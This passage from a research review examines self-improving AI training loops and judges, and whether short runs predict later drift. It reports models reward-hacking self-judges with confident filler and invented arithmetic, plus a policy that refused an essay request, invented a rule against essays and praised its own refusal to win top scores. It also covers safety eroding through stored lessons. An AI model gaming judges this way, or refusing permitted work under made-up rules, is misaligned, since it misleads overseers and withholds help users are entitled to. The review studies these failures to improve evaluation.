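This remedy works only if the judge can solve the task and a program can compare the answers. On programming problems, a very small judge became less reliable when it wrote a solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. Questions of honesty and safety rarely have a single answer that a judge could write in advance. They also tend to lack anything like an answer key, and without a grader whose errors are independent, an auditor cannot estimate λ.

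### Judges that mislead later

A self-judging loop can also work well for a long time before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a method called RLME on the same kind of school mathematics with the base version of Qwen3-4B. After each solution, they asked the model itself "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% across six trials, close to the results of training with the real answers.

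The researchers then kept training long after validation accuracy had levelled off. The reward continued to rise while accuracy dropped sharply, much as in the majority-voting runs that collapsed after several hundred steps. Many solutions now contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one solution to a problem whose correct answer was $3, the model gave $12 before doing any arithmetic, then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12 to support it.

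Both experiments used self-judging models of similar size, but one went wrong in the first round and the other much later, probably because the policies had different amounts of room to improve. Zhou's model could not write out its reasoning, which left it few legitimate ways to raise its score. In the other experiment, which allowed reasoning, better mathematics was probably the easiest way to earn reward until accuracy passed 90% and little was left to gain. At that accuracy, the pass rate cannot exceed accuracy by more than 10 points, but this limit rose once training began to make the answers worse, so the judge could overstate accuracy by more.

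Averaging the verdicts of four models smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts prevented it by showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, which kept accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy slipped only slightly.

The form of the reward may explain why so few prompts with known answers were enough, although the researchers did not test this. Training depends on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of a "Yes" from the judge. Once that probability is high for almost every answer, the rewards are all close to zero, and those prompts barely change the weights. On a prompt with a known answer, a wrong solution with a 1% chance of a "Yes" receives a reward of −4.6, while a correct one receives close to zero. A few such prompts could therefore have a large influence on each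 update.

Open-ended requests have no such key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a substitute. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against those judges for up to 1,200 steps. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

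Most policies trained with judges that scored immediately eventually earned the highest possible reward. The larger model's scores for the same policies rose and then fell. A bigger training judge generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but the larger model's scores had dropped badly for every policy by the end. Penalizing policies for moving away from the original model did not prevent this.

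The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, because the larger model's scores rose along with theirs. The larger model's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it had learned a trick. The larger model gave a 9 to a response in which the policy refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success, invented a rule against writing essays, marked the end of its answer and added a note praising the refusal.

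A run that stopped at 600 steps would probably have missed the trick. The results of a 1,200-step run looked like a breakthrough, and only reading the outputs revealed the trick. Another benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as its judge, did not expose it either, and the same policy beat the reference model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Newer judges may catch this trick, but the experiment shows how a second judge can make a failure look like a success.

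Part of the explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and so probably picked up some of its blind spots, which would push λ towards 1. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the resulting policies fell again, so the failure was visible. But GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so at least some of the weakness is common to several models.

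Testing the judges in advance would not have predicted these results. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The difference appeared only when policies trained against them.

### Scores from a judge that changes

In self-rewarding training, the judge changes in every round, so a higher score may reflect a more generous standard. Let Jₜ(S) be the average score that the judge from round t gives to the answers of model S. The rise between rounds one and three has two parts:

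J₃(S₃) − J₁(S₁) = [J₃(S₃) − J₃(S₁)] + [J₃(S₁) − J₁(S₁)].

The first bracket compares old and new answers by the same standard, and the second measures how far the standard moved. Suppose the loop's average score rises from 3.5 to 4.0, but the newest judge gives the old answers an average of 4.1. The standard has loosened by 0.6 points, and by the newest judge's standard the answers have become 0.1 points worse.

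Researchers can check whether the judge has changed with little extra work by saving the early answers, having a later judge grade them again, and comparing the two sets of grades. The comparison won't show which judge is right, though. The later judge might have become stricter about style and stopped catching false claims, and detecting that requires a reference that stays fixed while the loop runs.

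*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that evolves the code of AI agents together with the evaluators that grade them. Scores are comparable only within a period when the evaluator stays the same, and a new evaluator must first pass a check against independent ground truth. That check doesn't cover the work the evaluators go on to grade. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the panel that scored the system's mathematical proofs included its own grader. Without that grader, the evolved agent lost its apparent lead over a human-made design and scored about the same (4.03 against 4.08).

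Of the 90 studies in the census that call their own systems recursive self-improvement, 14 describe a system that changes its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests. Eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to check the changes against.

### What fresh outside labels add

Updating the judge can also make each round safer than the last. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores the policy. A fixed 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the people. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

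Over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall, became less severe with each round. In the first round, the quality score given by the larger model fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement had come by round three, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after round four. A team that stopped after the first round would have underestimated the method.

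Fresh labels help because a trained policy writes answers unlike those its reward model was trained on, including some that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Labeling comparisons of these new answers and training a new reward model on them corrects the mistakes the policy has just learned to exploit.

One version of the experiment trained each reward model only on the newest comparisons, the same amount of data as in round one, and still did much better than round one. The improvement probably came from labelling the policy's latest answers, since the amount of data hadn't changed. Using the comparisons from every round worked better still, which suggests that more data also helps. Every version received fresh labels, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without them.

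Fresh labels were not always enough either. The best results came from resetting the policy to its starting weights in every round. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous policy instead, it over-optimized again in round two, and its average quality stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four even though the judge had improved. Self-rewarding loops usually continue from the last round's weights and receive no outside labels, so they lack both conditions that worked best here.

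The policy in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, far fewer than current models. A more basic limitation is that the same 7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and measured the results. For any mistake this model makes consistently, λ is 1, and the policy could have learned to exploit that mistake without the measurements revealing it. Real human labels would remove that overlap, but Zhou cites earlier evidence that models trained on human feedback can also learn to mislead people.

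## Do values and safety behaviour drift over many rounds?

Values and safety behaviour can drift over many rounds, but how far depends on what each round passes on to the next. Few long runs have measured values, since most researchers who extend a run want to know whether accuracy keeps rising. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 help fill this gap, covering models that train on their own outputs, agents that learn from stored notes, and models that rewrite their own instructions. Where safety got worse, a short run would usually have shown much of the change, but a few changes came much later.

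### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, asked whether a model with some tendency will show more of it after training on its own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, like pressing a lift's call button twice. The researchers planted one trait at a time:

- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
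- "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or flattering the user
- misanthropy
- pessimism about Nvidia's share price
- misalignment, planted with examples of risky financial advice

They trained a model on a small set of examples of the trait, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. No judge selected the outputs. For the audit, GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 questions per trait, rating each answer from 1 to 100 for strength of the trait and separately for coherence.

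If s(M) is a model's average trait score, the change by round j is

Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed),

where M_seed is the model with the freshly planted trait. A run counts as amplification if Δⱼ reaches 15 points in any round from the fourth onwards.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, fine-tuning on free-form documents, and DPO. Fine-tuning on documents imitates the way AI-written web pages end up in the training data of later models. In the main experiments with chat answers and documents, the researchers reset the weights every round.

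In training on chat answers, traits mostly persisted or faded. The bliss score stayed roughly level when each round had 250 or 1,000 new examples, and in some settings the trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Smaller datasets gave erratic results. The lucky trait grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and trained each round on 30 or 40 new ones, but it had almost vanished by round six when they planted it with 26.

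Document training amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%). Five of these involved bliss, five involved pessimism about Nvidia, and two involved misalignment. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

Even these few cases were hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated the supervised runs in which a trait had grown, using new random choices. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained the seed model too. Part of the reason is that planting the trait was unreliable. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 18 raised the seed model's score from about 5 to above 80, so many retrained seed models probably had little of the trait to amplify.

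The definition of amplification can also miss slow drift. It excludes the first three rounds, so no three-round experiment could meet it. A trait that grew by half a point a round would gain only 10 points in 20 rounds and would not count. A trait that grew by 0.2 points in the first round, and by 10% more in each later round than in the one before, would gain 11.5 points and would not count either. The study is therefore good evidence against large, rapid amplification in these settings, but weaker evidence against the slow compounding that a short run is most likely to miss.

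### Why continued training made the difference

For each pair of answers in their main DPO experiments, Roe and colleagues took the chosen answer from the newest model and the rejected one from the original model, as if users consistently preferred the latest version. They then compared resets with continued training.

Continued training amplified traits in a wide range of settings. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment only slightly. The lucky score rose or held steady in most settings, and some runs reached an extreme form of the trait. The lucky trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the second-newest model instead of the original. With resets, the effect almost disappeared except in one setting, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate. There, the score stopped rising after the second round.

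A simple model shows why. Let Dⱼ be how much more of the trait the model has in round j than the original did. With a reset, training starts from the original and moves towards the previous model. A perfect copy gives Dⱼ = Dⱼ₋₁, and an imperfect one gives less. With continued training, the model starts where its predecessor finished and moves further from the original. If the size of that move is proportional to the existing gap, then

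Dⱼ = Dⱼ₋₁ + g·Dⱼ₋₁ = (1 + g)·Dⱼ₋₁,

which is compounding drift.

Roe and colleagues note that trait scores in the early rounds stayed very close to the original model's, even though successive models already differed enough to drive later growth. Someone who stopped after those rounds and looked only at the trait score could have concluded that nothing was happening.

The growth seems to require both carrying weights over between rounds and DPO's push away from an earlier version of the model in every round. Continued training alone did not cause it. The researchers found no amplification when they trained a model on its own documents without resets. In supervised runs on hopelessness, keeping the previous round's weights changed which runs grew but not the overall pattern. Imitating the last model's text only copies the trait, whereas DPO also pushes the model away from the earlier version.

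How far a short experiment generalizes depends on whether each round restarts from the same model or continues training the previous round's model. With resets, only the data change between rounds, so three rounds are a reasonable sample of later ones as long as the data stay similar. With continued training, round ten starts from a model unlike any that the first three rounds trained. A stable short run with resets is therefore weak evidence that continued training would be stable.

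The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues uses continued DPO but lacks the constant push towards one trait, because its judge chooses between answers from the current model. A trait would grow steadily only if the judge kept favouring it, which loops that select for a particular value test more directly. If human users reliably prefer flattery, a company that keeps updating one model on their ratings would be running something close to the continued DPO experiment.

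### When the text falls apart

In the supervised and document runs, the writing usually got worse as a trait grew stronger. One model with the luck trait reached almost the maximum trait score by producing little except lucky emojis, so its higher score may not reflect a stronger belief in luck. Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a natural defence, since nobody would want to keep using such a model.

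The defence is incomplete. Some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. In the continued DPO runs, coherence scores mostly stayed high as the trait grew. The clearest sign of damage was that sentences had become very short by round four, which a character count would reveal.

Checking for repetitive output would not necessarily have revealed the drift. The researchers estimated how many plausible next words the model was choosing among at each point. That number rose along with the lucky trait, so the model was becoming less predictable. The number dropped sharply only in the three runs where coherence broke down, and the drop came after the second or third round.

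A judge inside the loop might also remove the defence. These experiments trained on all of the model's answers, including incoherent ones. If a judge discarded the incoherent answers and kept fluent ones that showed the trait, the trait might grow with less visible damage. The study did not test this, but many self-training loops filter for quality. Loss of coherence is therefore a useful warning sign, but a fluent model still needs to be tested directly for the trait.

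### Agents that learn from stored experience

An agent's behaviour can change even if its weights do not. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that write and store a short lesson after each task. On later tasks, the agents retrieve the three most relevant lessons and read them along with the request.

All the tasks that produced lessons were harmless, such as household chores in a simulator. After every 20 household tasks and every 10 web tasks, the researchers gave the agents harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of those requests that the agent carried out. For all seven models, the rate rose early, levelled off and never returned to its starting point.

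The table shows results for five of the models on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks. For the last column, the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length to check whether a longer prompt could explain the change.

| Model | Before learning | With lessons | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
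| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

With only 100 tasks, chance could explain a rise as small as Claude's. But a different memory system in the same study, with lessons fixed in advance, raised the attack success rate for all seven models on all three safety tests, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the content of the lessons. The lessons describe how to get things done and rarely when to stop, so they encourage the agent to act. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless on its own.

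However, part of the rise reflects greater competence. Human annotators examined cases where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, the lesson mainly fixed the format of the agent's output in 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model. Formatting errors had previously stopped those agents from completing the harmful task, so the fix made them more dangerous without necessarily making them more willing to cause harm.

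One agent, using Qwen3-32B, continued for more than 800 tasks, and its attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a continuing decline in safety, but the two figures come from the start and end of the run, so they don't show a further decline after the 800th task. The test had 657 cases, so a 3-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The rate stayed above its starting level at every check in between, which is better evidence of a lasting change.

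When agents also stored memories of refusing harmful tasks, their attack success rate rose much less, but they completed fewer harmless tasks. An audit that measured only safety would have missed the drop in completed tasks.

### A slow decline and a sudden one

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways its designers did not intend. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

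To study the weights, they trained two 7-billion-parameter models with Absolute Zero, a loop in which a model sets itself programming tasks. Training lasted 200 steps, and every 10 steps they measured how often each model responded safely to harmful requests. This rate declined gradually throughout training. The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so checking it for dangerous content would not have revealed the problem. On a released Absolute Zero model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

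A short run would probably have missed this decline. If safety fell at a steady rate over 200 steps, only 15% of the total loss would occur in the first 30. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 400 requests. A test of that size, using the same requests at every checkpoint, would reliably show the trend within 30 steps only if the model lost more than 40 percentage points over the full 200. The true threshold may be lower, because Shao and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word, which removes some of the randomness.

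The result itself warrants caution because the published trend comes from smoothed curves, with no reported repeat runs. One of the two models was also a base model, which has not had the later training in refusal, so it may have had less safety behaviour to lose than a finished assistant.

Memory produced a much more sudden change. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent saved its past actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten new requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

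This resembles the threshold pattern, except that a chance event seems to have set the timing. If such an event had a 1 in 60 chance of happening in any round, a three-round run would have a 5% chance of including one, compared with 81% for a 100-round run. Repeating short runs would help, since twenty of them would together have a 64% chance of including at least one. But if the collapse required a large store of memories first, short runs would miss it however often researchers repeated them. One run with ten test requests can't distinguish these explanations.

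Two other experiments measured safety only before and after self-improvement:

- A coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of fixing software. Its refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought refusals back up to only 66.9%.
- A workflow optimizer spent 20 rounds rearranging how a model solved programming problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow wrote three answers and combined them, and the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

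The coding agent declined within three rounds. The workflow could have declined in any of its 20 rounds, because the researchers tested only the starting workflow and the best-performing one.

### Rewards that override training

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained models to behave in a particular way, then placed them where a different behaviour received a higher reward. The weights stayed fixed after training, and the models learned from a record of past actions and rewards that they read before each decision.

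In one test, a model could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2 points, or by writing code, for a penalty of 0.7. Easy problems rarely needed code, so reasoning alone earned more. The researchers gave the model between one and five rounds of experience with easy problems, then tested it on 157 hard ones, where code was often useful. They had first trained two versions of the model to use code, one with DPO and the other with GRPO. The table shows how often each model used code on the hard problems.

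| Rounds of easy problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DPO | Qwen3-4B with GRPO | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% | 47.1% |

By round three, the Qwen models had completed 62% to 76% of their five-round decline. Stopping after one round would have been misleading for two of them, because by then the untrained version was using code more often and the DPO version had hardly changed.

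Accuracy on the hard problems fell from 62.4% to 49.0% with DPO and from 59.2% to 45.2% with GRPO. The untrained version dropped from 54.8% to 50.3%, but with a standard error of about 4 points per score, that could be chance. This test shows that recent rewards can override training. But choosing when to write code is closer to a working habit than a value, so the test doesn't show that moral commitments are as easy to override.

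In a group experiment, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to "collude". If enough did, everyone gained; otherwise, the colluders lost money. Han and colleagues had trained some of the models against colluding. When two or four colluders were enough to succeed, collusion generally spread over the three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early failures usually reduced collusion, often almost to zero. The same loop could strengthen or reverse a behaviour, depending on the outcome of the opening rounds.

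The word "collude" may overstate the ethical stakes. In the published example, agents choose whether to invest in a shared pool that can benefit everybody. Agents that changed their choices after seeing others succeed may simply have learned to coordinate.

The remaining test had two groups bargain over a number, such as a night-time noise limit, for six rounds. Agents in one group were supposed to push the number up and those in the other to push it down. A proposal that failed to move it in the assigned direction counted as a role violation. For the untrained Qwen model, most of the increase in violations came immediately after the first round. The GPT models generally kept to their roles at first, but their violations often began rising faster around round three. A three-round experiment would have ended just as this problem became visible. The Qwen model that had trained with DPO kept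 its violations low throughout, so initial training did hold up in this test.

### What models write about their values

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation, but did not change their weights. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no more changes were needed.

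The models received one of three instructions: to do whatever they liked, to make themselves happier, or to make themselves better. There were 54 runs, three for each combination. Most could last up to 20 rounds, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model. They were already in the first prompt the models wrote. Stroganov found no run in which a model adopted deception, manipulation or power-seeking as a value.

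The evidence for stability over many rounds is weaker than you would expect from 54 runs. The 18 runs with the two Claude models stopped after about three rounds on average. Stroganov classified the meaning of the values only in the first and last prompts of each run. Between those points, the study tracked keywords, and 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core word groups (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty). Some of these losses came from shortening the prompt. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

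The fixed weights may also explain much of the stability. The same unchanged model wrote every version, and only the text passed from round to round, so the process is more like training with resets than continued training. Stroganov asked the unmodified models about their values. For each of the five models still available, the final prompts were closer to that model's own answers than to the other models'.

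A model may not behave honestly even if its prompt still endorses honesty. Stroganov compared answers written under successive prompts, using the same model as a blind judge and counting a verdict only if it held when the order of the answers was swapped. About 30% of the distinct words in a typical GPT-4o prompt were new each time, but GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt in eight of 18 comparisons and the answer from the newer one in three, so behaviour can get worse even while the core values remain in the prompt.

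These comparisons measured which answer served a request better, using questions that the models had written themselves. They were not designed to detect drift in honesty or safety. They also compared each prompt only with the one before it, which can hide a slow decline. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested is a clearer warning about relying on stated values. Its refusal rate fell by 45 points after it read notes about fixing software, even though no one had rewritten its stated principles.

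One change in the prompts took more than three rounds to appear. When GPT-4o rewrote its prompt to make itself happier, the versions from rounds three and four still described it as an AI that does not feel emotions as humans do. By round ten, it had removed every reference to being an AI, and its final prompt mentioned finding "deep joy". A shift like this could matter for honesty, but Stroganov did not test whether the model became more likely to mislead users about what it was.

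### Would three rounds have been enough?

The table compares the main results by what passes from one round to the next and when the change appeared.

| Experiment | What carries over | Length | When the change appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, supervised and document training with resets | Generated text | Up to at least 20 rounds | Rarely |
| Roe and colleagues, continued DPO | Weights and generated text | At least 4 rounds | After a slow start |
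| Zhao and colleagues, household and web agents | Stored lessons | 106 to more than 800 tasks | Early, then levelled off |
| Shao and colleagues, Absolute Zero | Weights | 200 steps | Gradually throughout |
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | Stored strategies | 3 rounds | By round three |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | Stored actions and ratings | 100 rounds | Suddenly at round 60 |
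| Han and colleagues, use of code | Record of rewards | 5 rounds | Mostly by round three |
| Han and colleagues, bargaining by GPT models | Record of rewards | 6 rounds | Often around round three |
| Stroganov, core stated values | System prompt | 1 to 101 rounds | Little change between first and last prompts |

Memory often changed behaviour quickly, probably because a stored lesson can take full effect the first time an agent reads it. Changes to the weights built up more slowly. Only the DPO experiments directly showed drift that appeared with continued training and almost vanished with resets. Shao and colleagues did not repeat Absolute Zero with resets, so their results don't show whether resets would have prevented its decline.

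A three-round experiment would almost certainly have missed the customer-service collapse, but that collapse was sudden. The continued DPO runs changed slowly enough at first that the first few trait scores could have looked normal, although shorter sentences might have revealed the change by round four. The Absolute Zero runs are the best example of slow drift in safety. Whether three rounds would have missed it depends on what counts as a round. Each step includes setting tasks, solving them and updating the weights. If each step counts as a round, three rounds would have shown almost nothing, but if all 200 steps count as one round, the first would have shown the whole decline.

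## Can the first rounds predict the later ones?

The first rounds can predict later ones a short way ahead if researchers measure what is driving the change and the loop keeps working the same way. Forecasts from the first round have held for about four rounds in small self-training loops. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, curves fitted to thousands of steps have predicted runs two to three times as long. But forecasters are poor at predicting failures, and a forecast of one property gives no information about properties that nobody measured.

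### Forecasting a value from one round of selection

Animal breeders can predict how much a trait will change in the next generation from how much it varies and how strongly they select for it. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher applied the same idea to self-training. The researcher fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to tend to either favor risky gambles or write insecure code.

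In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer, and the model trained on the two candidates the judge preferred. The researcher then measured the value again on separate prompts. For gambling, the value was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, a frozen copy of the original model rated the trained model's descriptions of its own coding habits from 0 to 1, where 1 was the most insecure.

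The forecast uses two quantities, calculated for each prompt's six candidates and averaged over prompts:

- Spread measures how much the candidates differ in how strongly they show the value, as a standard deviation.
- Agreement measures how closely the judge's choices follow the value, as a correlation between −1 and 1. It is positive if the judge tends to prefer candidates that show more of the value, and negative if it prefers those that show less.

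The rule is

next value ≈ average of the candidates + spread × agreement.

If the candidates average 0.40, with a spread of 0.20 and an agreement of 0.5, the next value should be 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.50. An agreement of −0.5 would make it 0.30. If all six candidates were equally risky, the spread would be zero and the value would stay at 0.40, whatever the judge preferred.

The rule can use spread × agreement without an extra constant because the judge keeps two of six candidates. If scores are normally distributed, the best two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1. The multiplier would be about 1.27 if the loop kept only the best candidate and about 0.70 if it kept the best three.

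The researcher checked the two halves of the rule separately. Over 367 rounds, spread × agreement explained about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set of candidates. Over 340 rounds, using the average of the kept answers to predict the model's next value gave a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 when assuming no change.

A harder test used only the measurements from round one and applied the rule repeatedly.

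| Forecast from round one | Mean error of the rule | Mean error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| One round ahead | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Four rounds ahead | 0.130 | 0.43 |
| Final value | 0.118 | 0.431 |

The rule did much better than assuming no change, but most of the movement came early. The no-change errors imply that the value had moved by 0.31 on average after one round and by only 0.43 after four, so a forecast that got the first round right had little further change to predict.

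The numbers also can't stay fixed indefinitely. In the example, adding 0.10 a round would take the value to 1.10 in the seventh round, above the maximum of 1. In practice, the spread has to shrink as the answers become more alike. If 95% of the answers choose the gamble, the spread can't exceed about 0.22.

Agreement is harder to forecast because training keeps changing the candidates, and a judge's preferences may track the value in one set of candidates but not in another. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, agreement shifted enough that the value rose in some runs and fell in others.

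Whether agreement is rising or falling is especially uncertain when it starts near zero. If there is no real relationship, a correlation across six candidates has a standard error of about 0.45. Averaging over 50 prompts reduces that to about 0.06, so a measured agreement of 0.05 would not be enough to determine the direction of change.

The researcher also added random noise to the rule to produce a range of possible outcomes. The predicted 80% ranges contained 89% of the final values, so they were slightly too wide. The researcher based the size of the noise on the errors in the measured runs, so this is a weaker test than forecasting new runs.

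Two interventions, each tried in a single run, support the idea that spread and agreement drive the change. In one run, the value had stopped changing because the candidates had become too similar, and adding answers from the original model made it change again. In the other, a judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed a value that had nearly reached the top of the scale.

These results cover two small models, one training method and two values that the researcher planted. Someone auditing an ordinary loop would first have to guess which values might drift, because the rule can't forecast a value nobody has scored.

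### Curves fitted to longer runs

For runs of hundreds of rounds or thousands of steps, researchers usually fit a curve to the score itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ].

C is the amount of training so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the limit the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of training at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

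The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with known answers. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Three repeat runs of their method suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for A.

Bailey and colleagues fitted the same curve to Self-Guided Self-Play, their 200-round loop for proving mathematical statements. Here, C is the number of outputs generated and R is the share of the original statements proved at least once. To check the fit, they refitted it without the last 10%, 20% and 30% of the data. Even the largest cut lowered the estimate of A by only 1.6%. They also fitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, and the estimates of A had a standard deviation of 1.1%.

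The fit was stable, but removing 30% of the data still leaves about 140 rounds, so the fit's stability doesn't show that anyone could have predicted round 200 from round three. Bailey and colleagues left out the first 100,000 outputs, roughly the first three rounds, because the rapid early gains did not represent the later trend. The usual self-training experiment would therefore end at about the point where the self-play fit begins. Khatri and colleagues also left out early data, starting most of their fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours.

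Early scores also contain little information about the limit. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R(C) − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)ᴮ.

A loop that approaches a high limit over many rounds can therefore have almost the same early scores as one that approaches a lower limit over fewer rounds. The table shows two hypothetical loops with B = 1. One reaches half of its eventual gain after 10 rounds and the other after 21.

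| Gain, in points | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 30 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 15.0 | 20 |
| Higher limit | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 23.5 | 40 |

One of the two self-training loops will eventually gain twice as much as the other, but after three rounds they differ by 0.4 points, far too little to detect with 800 prompts.

The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler formula,

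R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref),

where b is the rate of improvement and C_ref is a reference amount of training. This curve never levels off. Both formulas fitted the observed data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed training in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. A close fit therefore can't establish whether a plateau is coming, and the paper notes that the sigmoid's plateau usually appears only late in training.

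A theory of self-improvement offers a third curve. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, assume that a model learns from the gap between its ordinary answers and the better ones it can pick out by judging several attempts. If training closes the gap at a constant proportional rate k, then

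U(t) = U_∞ + c·e^(−kt),

where U is the model's uncertainty about its answers after t rounds, U_∞ is the limit, and c is the distance from the limit at the start. The curve fitted ten rounds well, with R² above 0.9, and the researchers propose using a few early rounds to decide how long to train.

In the six-round SCOPE run, in which a challenger wrote tasks from Wikipedia articles, such an early estimate would have been too high. An exponential curve fitted to the benchmark scores from the first three rounds, with the starting score held fixed, predicts 46.3 for round six and a limit of about 50.2. The actual score in round six was 44.8, and a fit to all six rounds puts the limit near 46.0. A team using the early fit would have expected about 7 more points after round three, while the full run suggests about 3.

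### What a fitted curve leaves out

A curve fitted to solve rates depends only on those rates and the amount of training. If two models solve the same number of problems at every checkpoint, their curves are identical, even if one has become less honest. Better solve-rate data or a closer fit would not reveal the difference.

In the self-play loop of Bailey and colleagues, for example, the curve for the version without the Guide showed that this version was slightly less effective, but not that most of its new problems had become artificial.

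Even when two tests both measure mathematical ability, progress on one may not predict progress on the other. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while scores on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. A forecast based on the held-out problems would have wrongly predicted continued gains on the benchmarks.

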